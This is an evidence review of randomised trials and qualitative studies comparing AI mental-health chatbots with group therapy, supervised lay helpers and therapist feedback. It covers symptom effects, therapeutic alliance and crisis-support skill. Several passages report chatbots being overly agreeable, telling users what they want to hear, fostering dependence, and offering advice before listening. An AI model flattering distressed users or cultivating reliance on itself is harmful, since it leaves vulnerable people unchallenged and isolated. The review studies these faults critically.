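The largest trial comparing a chatbot with human treatment tested Kai, which works inside WhatsApp and iMessage. The trial randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*). A later paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), appears to describe the same trial in more detail, with 977 students in the analysis.

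Kai combined free conversation with exercises from CBT and several other therapies, morning and evening check-ins, and a memory of earlier chats. Licensed clinicians reviewed conversations that its software flagged as high-risk. Students in group therapy met for 90 minutes a week in groups of about 20, with a licensed clinical psychologist who used many of the same methods. The table shows average scores from the later paper. The anxiety scale runs from 0 to 21 and the depression scale from 0 to 27.

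| Group | Anxiety at start | Anxiety after 12 weeks | Depression at start | Depression after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 7.64 | 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 7.88 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.91 | 8.90 |

Kai's advantage over group therapy on anxiety was about two points, and more than half of that came from anxiety rising among the therapy students. Students on the waiting list got worse by the same amount, so students' lives were probably getting more stressful during the trial, and Kai seems to have protected its users from that. Of the students who started above the usual cut-off for clinical anxiety, 56.5% of Kai's users were below it after 12 weeks, compared with 10.4% in group therapy and 7.3% on the waiting list.

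The comparison with human help is much weaker evidence, because the group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety and so was easy to beat. On depression, the therapy did 1.25 points better than the waiting list, and Kai did only 0.65 points better than the therapy. The 0.65-point difference did not pass the stricter test that Shoshani and colleagues used because they were comparing several outcomes. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress changed by about the same amount in all three groups.

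Students also got very different amounts of individual attention. Kai's users averaged 82 minutes a week with it. If a group of 20 shared its 90 minutes equally, each student would have had four and a half minutes to speak. A trial against individual therapy or groups of six or eight would be a harder test for the chatbot. Three months later, Kai's advantage in reducing anxiety was still about 1.6 points, though over a third of the students did not complete that follow-up.

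Anat Shoshani, who led the trial, is the chief psychologist of the company that makes Kai, according to HCPLive's interview *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. An independent research assistant randomly assigned participants to groups, and the data analysts did not know who was in which group. In the interview, Shoshani said that the result calls for caution and suggested that a weekly group might not have been enough support during a long period of stress in Israel.

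Lonely students gained the most from Kai. Its advantage over the waiting list on anxiety was 2.9 points among students who were much lonelier than average and 1.1 points among the least lonely. The lonelier group also wrote about twice as many words to it each week. This fits the trial of friendly phone calls, in which company alone made isolated people less distressed. Across all of Kai's users, those who sent more messages improved more, though people may also write more when a chatbot is already helping them.

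An earlier trial compared a clinician-led CBT group with Woebot, a chatbot that mostly followed scripts. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reports that four weeks of Woebot were non-inferior to the group for depression, but the review found no effect size or significance test for the result. Trials that compare chatbots with individual treatment are rarer still. One registered in 2025, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Intervention and Individual Psychological Counseling on Emotional Distress*, is designed to assign 222 young adults to a chatbot called Emohaa, traditional counselling or a waiting list.

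### Against supervised lay helpers

Proponents of AI support argue that a chatbot can do what a lay helper does, so the most relevant trial would compare the two directly. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, with 90 young Chinese adults who had mild to severe anxiety. Thirty had CBT sessions by text with a chatbot, thirty had them with trained students, and thirty had no treatment. The sessions lasted an hour and took place twice a week for four weeks.

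The lay helpers were ten psychology and psychiatry undergraduates, whom the researchers picked from 30 candidates after three months of teaching, practice with a simulated client, role plays and a competence test. An experienced psychotherapist supervised them throughout. Participants in both treatment groups believed they were talking to an AI. The students learned to write like one, and none of their clients told the researchers they suspected a human. The design therefore compares only what the students and the AI wrote, without any advantage from knowing that a person cares.

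Anxiety fell by 3.57 points on a 21-point scale with the student helpers and by 1.94 points with the chatbot, but neither group did significantly better than the untreated group in the main analysis. When the researchers excluded the three people who had dropped out, the students' clients did significantly better than the untreated group, but the chatbot users still did not. The students' result is fragile because it depends on excluding three people, and with 30 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

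The groups differed most clearly in how much they thought the sessions had helped. On a scale from 15 to 75, the students' clients gave an average rating of 63.7 and the chatbot's users 54.0, a gap of nearly one standard deviation. Since both groups thought they had an AI therapist, the higher rating can't have come from a preference for human therapists. Anxiety stopped falling after two weeks among the chatbot's users but kept falling among the students' clients.

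The trial is still weak evidence about today's chatbots because it tested GPT-3.5, which was already old when the trial took place in 2024. The lay helpers were not at their best either. They typed slowly, some clients found their imitation of an AI mechanical, and they lacked the session-by-session plans that the successful programmes in Pakistan, India and Zimbabwe relied on. The analysis is also exploratory. Huang and colleagues selected the anxious participants from a larger project. They report finalising the selection rules in April 2024, after data collection, but also report that the trial ran from August to October of that year.

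This trial is still the closest thing to a direct test of whether a chatbot can replace a supervised lay helper. Its results lean towards the lay helper but are inconclusive. A larger trial would need a current model, a proper manual for both kinds of helper, and several hundred people per group to show that the chatbot is no worse.

### How well chatbots carry out a therapy

Chatbots can write like therapists. Kuta and colleagues cite a study in which therapists distinguished transcripts of chatbot conversations from those of human therapy with 53.9% accuracy, no better than guessing. But a conversation can sound like CBT without containing the right exercise for the person, and a transcript doesn't show whether the client did the exercise.

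Huang and colleagues gave the chatbot in their trial detailed instructions, based on CBT textbooks, to separate users' emotions, thoughts and behaviour and then help them find more useful thoughts and habits. In interviews, users said they liked its wide knowledge and the ease of talking to it, and felt less worried about privacy and stigma. They also complained that it followed a formula, asked questions that led nowhere and gave idealistic or impractical advice. They thought the student helpers were better at spotting irrational beliefs and seeing things from the client's point of view.

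These complaints concern tailoring, which means fitting a general method to one person's life. A chatbot may correctly advise an anxious student to test a fear by speaking up in a seminar, but a good helper also finds out that the student has no seminars this month and suggests asking a question in a shop instead. A newer model may do this better, and Limbic built separate software to choose exercises for each user. In the randomised comparison, though, Limbic's app relieved symptoms no more than an untailored workbook.

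Tailoring may matter less for depression, since behavioural activation is simple enough for briefly trained helpers to teach well. It probably matters more in exposure therapy, where the helper has to find situations that frighten the person enough to be useful but not so much that they give up.

### What the pooled trials show

Estimates of the average effect have shrunk as trials have accumulated. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (2023) pooled 15 trials of all types of AI chatbots and found an effect of 0.64 standard deviations for depression. A later analysis of 18 trials, summarised in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, found effects of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. Most of those 18 trials compared a chatbot with a waiting list, no treatment or reading material.

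Zhang, Zhang and colleagues pooled 14 trials of generative chatbots, with 6,314 participants, in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (2025). The average effect on depression, anxiety and similar problems was 0.30, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.59. The review excluded trials in which the comparison group also had a chatbot, so the figure includes everything that comes with having one. Chatbots that mainly offered company and emotional support had larger effects than those that helped with tasks such as exercises. This would fit the common factors view, but it comes from comparing a few trials with different participants, and researchers did not assign people to one type or the other.

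A larger review appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in late 2026. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises its results from 20 randomised trials. Generative chatbots reduced depressive symptoms by 0.21 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.41. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 standard deviations and could be due to chance. When the reviewers used a more cautious method, which allows for uncertainty about how much the trials' true effects differ, the range for depression also included zero.

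Effect sizes are easier to judge as questionnaire points. Depression scores among students in the Kai trial had a standard deviation of 5.16 points on a 27-point questionnaire, so an effect of 0.21 is about 1.1 points (0.21 × 5.16). The table converts other results from this report the same way.

| Result for depression | Standard deviations | Points out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbots, average of 20 trials | 0.21 | 1.1 |
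| Lowest and highest plausible values for that average | 0.02 and 0.41 | 0.1 and 2.1 |
| Unguided internet CBT, after adjustment for weak and unpublished studies | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| Lay helpers against enhanced usual care | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| Smallest change that matters to a patient | 0.58 | 3.0 |

On this evidence, a generative chatbot is about as useful as an internet programme that people work through alone. Lay helpers had a somewhat larger effect even though most of their comparison groups received improved usual care. The comparison is rough, since the lay helpers' patients were often more depressed and so had more room to improve. An average benefit of one point is too small for most individuals to notice, but it could still mean that a few more people in every hundred recover.

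The results disagree most on anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, from November 2026, found an effect of 0.40 for depression but 0.03 for anxiety, based on eight trials with 1,161 participants. The range for anxiety excluded effects above about 0.15. This would make sense if treating anxiety requires exposure and most chatbots mainly talk. By contrast, Kai did two points better than a waiting list, but its users were worried students who had not been selected for an anxiety disorder.

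Effects also vary widely between chatbots. Zhang and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range where the true effect of a new trial would probably fall. It ran from 0.85 in favour of the comparison group to 1.67 in favour of the chatbot. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* found a similar spread across 11 trials, from 0.58 against the chatbot to 1.50 in its favour. Results for one chatbot are therefore a poor guide to how another will perform. For example, an AI health chatbot brought no benefit for anxiety or depression around childbirth (Shroff, 2026, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*).

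The quality of the trials is another reason for caution. According to Yesil, 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias and two had a low risk. Few followed people for longer than three months, and most provided little information about safety. In trials such as Kuta and colleagues', participants know whether they have the chatbot and rate their own symptoms, so those pleased to have it may report feeling better than they do. People who lose interest may stop answering the questionnaires. Both problems tend to make chatbots look better than they are, so the true average effect could be below 0.21.

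### Generative and rule-based chatbots

If natural, sympathetic conversation is what helps, generative chatbots should do better than rule-based ones, which follow a script. Du, Ren and colleagues looked for this advantage across 15 studies in their paper *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (2025). Most of its authors worked for a Chinese technology company.

| Type of chatbot | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
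|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.27 (range 0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (range −0.07 to 0.37) |
| Generative | 0.41 (range −0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (range −0.33 to 1.76) |

Generative chatbots had higher average effects, but the evidence on them was so limited that the ranges include both a large benefit and serious harm. The only clear result was a small effect of rule-based chatbots on depression. The 2023 review found larger effects for generative chatbots than for others. Zhang and colleagues also cite an analysis in which generative chatbots did better against depression, but Yesil concludes from the newer evidence that simpler systems do about as well.

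Very few trials have directly compared generative and rule-based chatbots, so nearly all of these conclusions come from comparing separate groups of trials. The 20-trial review found that generative chatbots held people's interest better and came across as more empathetic than rule-based ones, but people rated their bond with the chatbot no higher than with other conversational software.

Older, scripted chatbots could already reduce symptoms considerably. In one trial, two weeks with Woebot lowered depression by 0.44 standard deviations more than a self-help e-book, according to *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*. Limbic's generative app did not show as large an advantage over its workbook, but that was a stricter comparison because the workbook contained the same exercises as the app.

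Models have improved a great deal since these trials. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, and participants in Kuta and colleagues' trial used GPT-4o in the winter of 2024 to 2025. Later models may be better at tailoring exercises and remembering what a person said last week, but that would not necessarily reduce symptoms more.

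## Can people bond with an AI helper, and does it matter that they know it is a machine?

Many people form something like a relationship with a chatbot while knowing that it is a machine. Therabot's users rated their alliance with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist. People do expect less from a message, and often value it less, if they think software wrote it. It is unclear whether they also improve less. A Swedish trial varied whether AI or a human wrote patients' feedback, and which of the two patients were told had written it, and neither made a measurable difference. But the trial was too small to show that AI and human feedback are equally good, and patients who received no feedback did about as well as the rest.

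### What an alliance score for a chatbot means

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that Therabot's users scored an average of 3.59 (SD 1.27) on a version of the Working Alliance Inventory, and calls this comparable to outpatient psychotherapy. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise* (2025), users reached that level within four weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) makes a similar comparison for the degree to which participants could trust and communicate with Therabot.

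This comparison is loose because the trial had no therapist group and the human figure has to come from other patients in other studies. The meaning of the score also depends on the answer scale, which differs between versions of the inventory. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 3.59 is somewhat above neutral, and a standard deviation of 1.27 would put roughly a third of users below neutral. On the full version's scale from 1 to 7, the same average would be slightly below neutral.

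More fundamentally, the questionnaire assumes two people. A therapist may or may not respect a patient, so the patient can judge whether "My therapist and I respect each other" is true. A chatbot user who agrees with the statement could mean that the replies are polite, that they feel respectful, or that the software actually respects her, and her score would be the same in each case. "We agree on what is important for me to work on" is easier to apply to a chatbot, because the user can judge whether its suggestions fit her aims.

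An average alliance score can hide the difference between finding a chatbot useful and feeling attached to it. Suppose one user rates a chatbot 5 out of 5 for tasks, 5 for goals and 2 for the bond, and another rates it 4 for all three. Both have an alliance score of 4, but the first has found a useful tool and the second feels some attachment. In Yesil's summary of 20 trials, people rated their bond with generative and scripted chatbots about the same. Generative chatbots should have scored higher if alliance scores mainly reflected how natural and warm a conversation is.

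Researchers have adapted the questionnaires for software. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-item digital version of the Working Alliance Inventory and a 25-item questionnaire for apps that people use alone. On the six-item version, 1 means "strongly agree" and 7 means "strongly disagree", so low scores indicate a strong alliance, the reverse of the original. Xu and colleagues doubt that any of these questionnaires fully captures a relationship with a chatbot that remembers little and that a person has known for only a few weeks.

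In one study, 26 adults used the chatbots Woebot and Wysa for four weeks and were asked to describe their relationship with them. They filled in weekly surveys, sent screenshots and gave interviews. Eighteen reported a bond or a "light bond" with at least one of the chatbots, and eight reported none. People with low wellbeing and people with high wellbeing both formed bonds.

Whether participants bonded with the chatbot depended largely on how well it suited them. They differed on whether they or the chatbot should lead the conversation, and some wanted to type freely while others were content with prepared answers. They also cared whether the advice worked, whether the chatbot seemed caring, and whether they could talk privately without being judged. This small study suggests that no single conversational style will work for every user.

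People can also report a steady alliance with an AI helper without improving much more than people who have no helper. *Anna vs. Judith* (2026) randomly assigned 102 adults with social anxiety disorder to AI-delivered psychodynamic therapy, AI-delivered CBT or a waiting list. Both AI therapy groups formed an alliance early and kept it, but after four weeks neither was doing significantly better than the waiting list.

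### How users describe trust and attachment

In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 adults who already used general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support at least once a week. Participants wrote a diary entry after each such conversation for two weeks, and the researchers then interviewed them.

Nearly all the participants (22) thought of the chatbot as a mixture of person and machine. One described talking every other day to something with no face, body or real emotions, and coming to see it as "my friend, maybe like, you know, best friend". Eleven said they used the chatbot more often or by habit as their trust grew. They also described feeling close to it, and this closeness did not depend on mistaking it for a person. Several had begun with practical questions and moved on to personal ones almost by accident.

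For 17 participants, part of the attraction was safety from judgement and gossip. "It can't form opinions about you," one explained. Herbener and Damholdt see this inability as a loss, which they call the genuineness gap. The two views can both be right, since a man who has never told anyone about his drinking may find it easier to tell a chatbot but get less from its kind reply than from a friend's.

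Trust also grew with control. Seventeen participants described learning to shape the chatbot's replies by rewriting their instructions or correcting its tone, and 21 were aware that they steered the conversation. A lay helper with a manual, by contrast, brings a plan and keeps returning to it. People may therefore trust a chatbot much as they trust a tool they have adjusted to their own taste.

Half of the participants worried about this agreeableness. They thought a chatbot would tell them what they wanted to hear, and they feared depending on something that never challenged them or using it in place of other people. One suspected that companies would lose customers if their chatbots kept disagreeing with users. Thirteen participants had felt stigma or come into conflict with others over their use of AI. All the participants were committed users who volunteered, so the study misses people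 who tried a chatbot and disliked it. The researchers also excluded people taking psychiatric medication.

*Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) draws on a much larger set of accounts: 5,126 Reddit posts about using AI for emotional support or therapy, from 47 mental health communities. Language models labelled each post, including whether the writer felt a bond with the AI, whether it helped with suitable tasks, whether it fitted the writer's goals, and whether the writer's overall view was positive. The researchers measured how closely each label went with a positive view, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link).

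| Part of the alliance | Link with a positive view of the AI |
|---|---|
| Agreement on tasks | 0.93 |
| Agreement on goals | 0.79 |
| Bond | 0.12 |

The high figures for tasks and goals are partly circular, because a sentence saying that a chatbot helped someone through breathing exercises will probably get both the "task" and "positive" labels. The low figure for bond is more informative, because it means many people who felt attached to an AI were unhappy about it. Posts that combined a strong bond with a negative view often described dependence. This was most common when people used the AI for company, and dependence was the most frequent concern in the whole collection.

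Only 1,280 of the posts compared AI with human therapy. Half of these called the AI worse, 37% saw it as an addition to therapy and 13% called it better, often because the writer could not get professional care. People who post on Reddit are not typical patients, and Aghakhani and Rezapour did not measure anyone's symptoms. Still, their results give reason to doubt that a strong bond with a chatbot is a good sign in itself. In therapy, the bond usually comes with a shared plan, and without one it may only bring the person back for more reassurance.

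### Blind comparisons of supportive messages

Readers rate AI-written messages well when they do not know who wrote them. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) asked 54 psychologists and doctors to rate replies to patients in an online CBT programme for functional somatic disorder, a condition with persistent, disabling bodily symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better.

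The researchers wrote the patients' messages themselves. Raters saw five of these messages, each with one reply from a human therapist and one from Llama 3.1 70B, and scored every reply from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 70B is an older open-weight model, which the researchers ran on their own computers, as a clinic might to protect patients' privacy. Four psychologists with experience of the programme wrote the human replies, taking about 18 minutes for each. The model received the same short description of the treatment, and the researchers used its first answer each time.

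| Quality | AI replies | Human replies |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 |
| Professionalism | 4.25 | 4.11 |
| Keeping to the treatment programme | 4.13 | 4.13 |
| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 |

Chance could explain every difference except the one in empathy, and Lamm and colleagues consider that one too small to matter. Raters correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI replies, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

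Thirty of the raters also left written comments, which were less favorable to the AI. They tended to describe the AI replies as polished and kind but also generic, impersonal and detached from what the patient had written. Some found the empathy excessive and the advice so undemanding that it might encourage patients to keep avoiding things. The raters described the human replies as less tidy but more concrete, with a better balance between warmth and challenge.

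Lamm and colleagues suggest that a single rating for each quality may be too crude to pick up such faults, or that people with complaints were more likely to comment. The faults would matter in treatment either way. If a patient writes that she skipped her planned walk because her legs felt heavy, a reply that praises her for listening to her body may score well for empathy, but one that proposes a five-minute walk tomorrow, the kind of push exposure therapy depends on, may do her more good.

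The test used only five invented messages, and no patient read the replies. The therapists' replies were translated from Danish into English, which may have made them read less smoothly than the model's. More capable models may write less generic replies, particularly if they can see a patient's earlier messages.

Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, summarise other blind tests in which clinicians and lay readers often did little better than chance at telling AI replies from human ones, and sometimes preferred the AI's. In a 2023 study, lay readers found ChatGPT's answers to everyday mental health problems at least as authentic, professional and practical as those written by people. In another 2023 study, volunteers supporting their peers by text had conversations rated 19.6% more empathic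 when an AI system helped them write. That experiment is closest to the work of a lay helper, though the AI assisted the volunteers and did not replace them.

### What a label changes

People using a chatbot normally know that a machine is writing the replies, but readers in blind tests don't. Lamm and colleagues cite several experiments in which readers found replies less trustworthy and lower in quality when they were labeled as written by AI. They worry that patients who know a therapist used AI to write a message may find its empathy less genuine.

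The gap could arise because an AI label lowers a message's ratings or because a human label raises them. In a 2024 experiment by Jain, Pareek and Carlbring, described by Hlynsson and colleagues, readers rated the human replies higher once they learned who had written what, while ratings of the AI replies hardly changed. If both kinds of reply scored 7 out of 10 in a blind test and the human ones rose to 8 when readers learned the source, the AI replies would trail by a point even though readers rated them no lower than before.

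Higher ratings for messages that readers believe a human wrote would fit the genuineness gap. But these experiments record a reader's quick judgement, so they don't show whether a patient who gets such messages for weeks recovers more slowly when she believes they come from a machine.

### How the Stockholm trial separated author from label

Hlynsson and colleagues tested this in patients. They recruited 263 Swedish adults with social anxiety disorder for a nine-week internet CBT programme that included exposure exercises. Participants in four of the six groups sent in homework and received written feedback on it about once a week. The researchers varied the author of the feedback and, separately, what participants were told about the author.

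| Who wrote the feedback | What participants were told | People | Average guess afterwards (0 = certainly AI, 100 = certainly human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 44 | 22 |
| AI | Human | 44 | 35 |
| Human | Human | 45 | 58 |
| Human | AI | 43 | 30 |
| Nobody (programme only) | | 44 | |
| Nobody (waiting list) | | 43 | |

In an ordinary comparison, patients with an AI helper know that they have one, so worse results could come from worse messages or from lower expectations. Varying the author and the label independently separates these causes. Comparing the first two groups with the next two shows the effect of the author, because each pair contains one group told "AI" and one told "human". Comparing the groups told "AI" with those told "human", regardless of who wrote the messages, shows the effect of the label. Comparing these four groups with the group that gets the programme alone shows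 whether feedback helps at all.

The human feedback came from three licensed psychologists and ten psychology students in their final term. They knew that patients might be told an AI had written the messages, but not which patients would be told this. The AI feedback came from OpenAI models, mainly GPT-5.1. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), the system used the manual for the current module, the participant's weekly anxiety scores, and earlier homework and messages. A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it was sent.

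Before group assignment, 349 people rated the treatment's credibility twice, once imagining feedback from a human therapist and once from an AI. Of these, 74% found it more credible with a human, 14% found it more credible with AI, and 12% rated both equally.

The results did not match these expectations. The trial measured social anxiety with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, where higher scores mean worse anxiety. Participants started at about 40. The table shows the estimated differences at the end of treatment.

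| Comparison | Difference in points | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Any treatment against the waiting list | 13.6 lower | 18.0 lower to 9.3 lower |
| AI-written against human-written feedback | 1.2 higher | 3.6 lower to 5.9 higher |
| Told "AI" against told "human" | 0.7 lower | 5.5 lower to 4.1 higher |
| Any feedback against none | 1.0 higher | 4.7 lower to 6.6 higher |

The treatment clearly worked, since the waiting-list group's anxiety score stayed at about 40. Neither who wrote the feedback nor how it was labeled made a detectable difference to anxiety or alliance. Participants with feedback rated alliance every week, and it rose during treatment. Those with AI feedback reported an average of 4.4 negative effects, such as stress or painful memories, and those with human feedback reported 3.7, a difference that could be due to chance.

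In Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), Per Carlbring reports that some people who received AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well. When the researchers offered at the end to tell participants who had written the feedback, only about one in five wanted to know.

### Why the result does not prove equality

Hlynsson and colleagues had set a non-inferiority margin of 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.3 points. The AI feedback did not meet this standard, because a shortfall of up to 5.9 points remained possible. In a second analysis, they estimated a 79% probability that the true difference was within the margin in either direction, a 17% probability that AI was worse by more than the margin, and a 4% probability that it was better by more than the margin.

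Dropout makes the estimate less certain, because only 48 of the 88 people in each group answered the final questionnaire. Stockholm University reports final averages of about 28 with AI feedback and 26 with therapist feedback. For the people who answered, the paper gives 28.2 and 24.2, a gap of four points. The university's 26 probably comes from taking the whole therapist group's starting average, 40.4, and subtracting the average improvement among those in the group who answered, 14.2 points.

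The gap shrinks to 1.2 points in the main analysis because that analysis also uses the weekly scores of people who later dropped out, and because those who stayed with a therapist had started with slightly milder anxiety. Among only the people who finished, the gap was 3.1 points, with a plausible range from 1.2 in favour of AI to 7.5 in favour of therapists. The main analysis is better if the dropouts' weekly scores are a good guide to how they would have done, but nobody can check whether they are.

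The test of the label is weakened by the fact that many participants did not believe what they were told. Those who were told that a human wrote their feedback guessed 46.5 on average at the end, slightly on the AI side of "no idea". Their consent form had warned that the researchers might mislead them. False information did reduce the benefit in Vanda Faria's antidepressant trial, but the false information there was about whether the treatment could relieve anxiety at all. In the Stockholm study it was about who commented on the homework, so everyone could still believe in the CBT programme.

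A more basic problem is that the weekly comments may have added little to this programme. People without feedback ended at an average of 24.4 points, compared with 26.2 for those who had it. If the comments added little, good and bad ones would produce similar results, and the trial could not have detected a difference between skilled and poor authors. This is a realistic possibility, because Karyotaki and colleagues found that a guide made only a small difference in depression. However, only 20 of the 44 people without feedback answered at the end, so the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit.

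The results apply only to AI under supervision, and Carlbring himself points out that the study did not test AI working alone. The psychologist who checked the AI messages never changed one. This could mean that they were all good enough, or that reviewers stop checking carefully when most drafts read well, a risk that Lamm and colleagues raise about such systems. The AI also had a narrow task, because the modules taught the CBT and set the exercises for every treated group. A chatbot that has to choose the exercises itself would have a much harder task.

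The trial also stopped early. According to its registration, the researchers planned to recruit 480 people, 80 in each group. They registered it on 9 April 2026, about seven months after recruitment began, so outsiders cannot use the registration to confirm that they chose the margin and main outcome before collecting any data. Within the past three years, Carlbring has received fees from OpenAI, whose models the trial used.

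The researchers plan a larger study. If it measured the same 1.2-point difference, staying within the margin would require a plausible range that extends no more than about 2.2 points on either side, compared with 4.8 points in this trial. The width of the range shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the study would need nearly five times as many, or about 850 across the four feedback groups if dropout stayed the same.

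## What do supervised human helpers provide that AI systems lack?

The most successful lay helpers had a tested skill or a trusted job, a written method, a supervisor and, in most programmes, somewhere to send a patient in danger. The general chatbots that many people use for emotional support have almost none of these. Companies could add most of them, and some therapy chatbots already have a method and clinical staff. Language models also tend to advise too early and agree too readily, but developers can probably reduce both faults. No software can sit with a patient at home, be held personally responsible for a mistake or give up anything for the person it helps. Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but nobody has shown that chatbot use is the cause.

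### How AI services compare with the lay helpers' conditions

SUMMIT's non-specialists had to pass a role-play and an exam before treating anyone in the trial. CalMatters' *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that anyone can reach in a few clicks. Its only visible credential is its claim to be an expert in "empathy" and "active listening".

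AI systems should be easier to test than human helpers, because every user gets the same model and a developer can run it through thousands of difficult conversations before release. But the results apply only to the version tested, whereas a lay helper's warmth and skill rarely change suddenly. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18 American adults who used general chatbots for emotional support, warns that a model update can disrupt a relationship the user has come to rely on.

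Supervision is harder to copy. Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* that clinicians wrote the scripts for older chatbots and were responsible for them. When a script didn't fit, the user got an irrelevant reply and could tell something had gone wrong. A generative model writes fluent replies that nobody has read in advance, so bad ones are harder to spot.

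| What lay helpers had | General chatbot | Chatbot built for therapy | Could a company supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested skill or trusted role | A user sees no test of helping skill | Some have trials behind them | Yes, with a new test after each update |
| Written method | Only if the user asks for one | Usually | Yes |
| Fixed course of sessions | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Continuing supervision | No clinician follows the user | Staff reviewed risky conversations in some trials | Yes, but people have to do it |
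| Route to emergency care | Usually a crisis line's number | The same, plus staff in some trials | Partly, because someone has to respond |

The cost of supervision grows with the number of users. Therabot's staff had to step in about once for every four users. At that rate, a service with a million users would need 250,000 interventions. OpenAI has estimated that more than a million ChatGPT users, about 0.15%, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each of them, it would take about 167,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 90 people. That is far less than the weekly supervision lay helpers had, and it relies on the company's own software to find the right users. But a large company could afford this kind of review, so the lack of it is mostly a decision about money and privacy.

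### Advising too early

People in acute distress can take in little new information, so guidance on crisis support puts listening before advice. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) tested whether language models follow this order. The researchers wrote profiles of seven people who had just learned that a close relative had dementia, and had GPT-4.1 play them. Four models then advised each of the seven, and another model, GPT-5.4, scored the 28 conversations.

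| Model giving advice | Amount written, relative to the simulated person | Times per conversation it offered solutions too early | Crisis support skill (0 to 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.8 times | 0.7 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 times | 1.0 | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9 times | 0.7 | 31.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.3 times | 4.3 | 19.6 |

All four models wrote more than the person they were advising, and all sometimes proposed solutions before finding out what was going on. But the scoring model flagged no conversation in which a model hurried past the person's feelings. A typical failure was therefore a sympathetic sentence followed by a long plan, which a woman who had heard the diagnosis that morning would struggle to use.

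The ratios are a rough measure because they depend on how much GPT-4.1 wrote when it played the relative, and typed advice tends to be longer than a typed worry. Fonseca and colleagues did not compare the models with human helpers, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. The large gap between Mistral Medium and the others suggests that models give advice early because of how companies train them, and that this can change.

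### Repairing a strained conversation

Even good helpers sometimes annoy or misunderstand people, and patients whose therapists repair the resulting ruptures tend to do better and drop out less. During a rupture, patients may withdraw by giving one-word answers or agreeing without meaning it, or they may confront the therapist, for example by complaining that the exercises are useless.

Lee and colleagues wrote 21 short conversations between a client and a chatbot, each with signs of a rupture. In one, a client laughs off a fight with her sister and adds smiley emojis. They asked 22 clinicians and trainees to each read seven of the conversations, identify the rupture, describe how they would repair it, and rate repairs written by ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.

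The models identified the broad type of rupture correctly in every conversation, and the clinicians did so 73% of the time. This doesn't show that the models understood the clients better, because the researchers had written each conversation to match a category in a manual, and the models mostly matched explicit phrases to categories. The clinicians considered why a client might be speaking that way. One pointed out that short answers may be normal for a particular client rather than a sign of strain.

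The clinicians rated the models' repairs 2.99 out of 5 on average. Several thought the repairs were a reasonable first step and better than expected. The clinicians' most common criticism was that the models acknowledged the problem and then went straight to a solution. They said they would usually validate the client's complaint, ask an open question, explain the reason for an exercise, and then adjust the plan with the client.

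The score of 2.99 has no human benchmark, since nobody rated the clinicians' own repairs. The raters also knew they were judging a chatbot, and only five of the 22 had a positive view of AI in counselling. When Lamm and colleagues hid who had written the replies, AI and human replies got nearly the same overall score. Lee and colleagues found that the clinicians used a wider range of repair strategies than the models, but each model had to pick one strategy per conversation, while the clinicians could name several.

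Software can probably learn to repair ruptures better than this. *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026) reports on AI counsellors built to notice strain, repair it and adjust the session plan. They resolved most major ruptures with simulated clients, and licensed therapists found the repairs largely appropriate. However, each simulated client had only one session and showed displeasure more clearly than real people often do, since a real client who is annoyed with a chatbot may just close the app.

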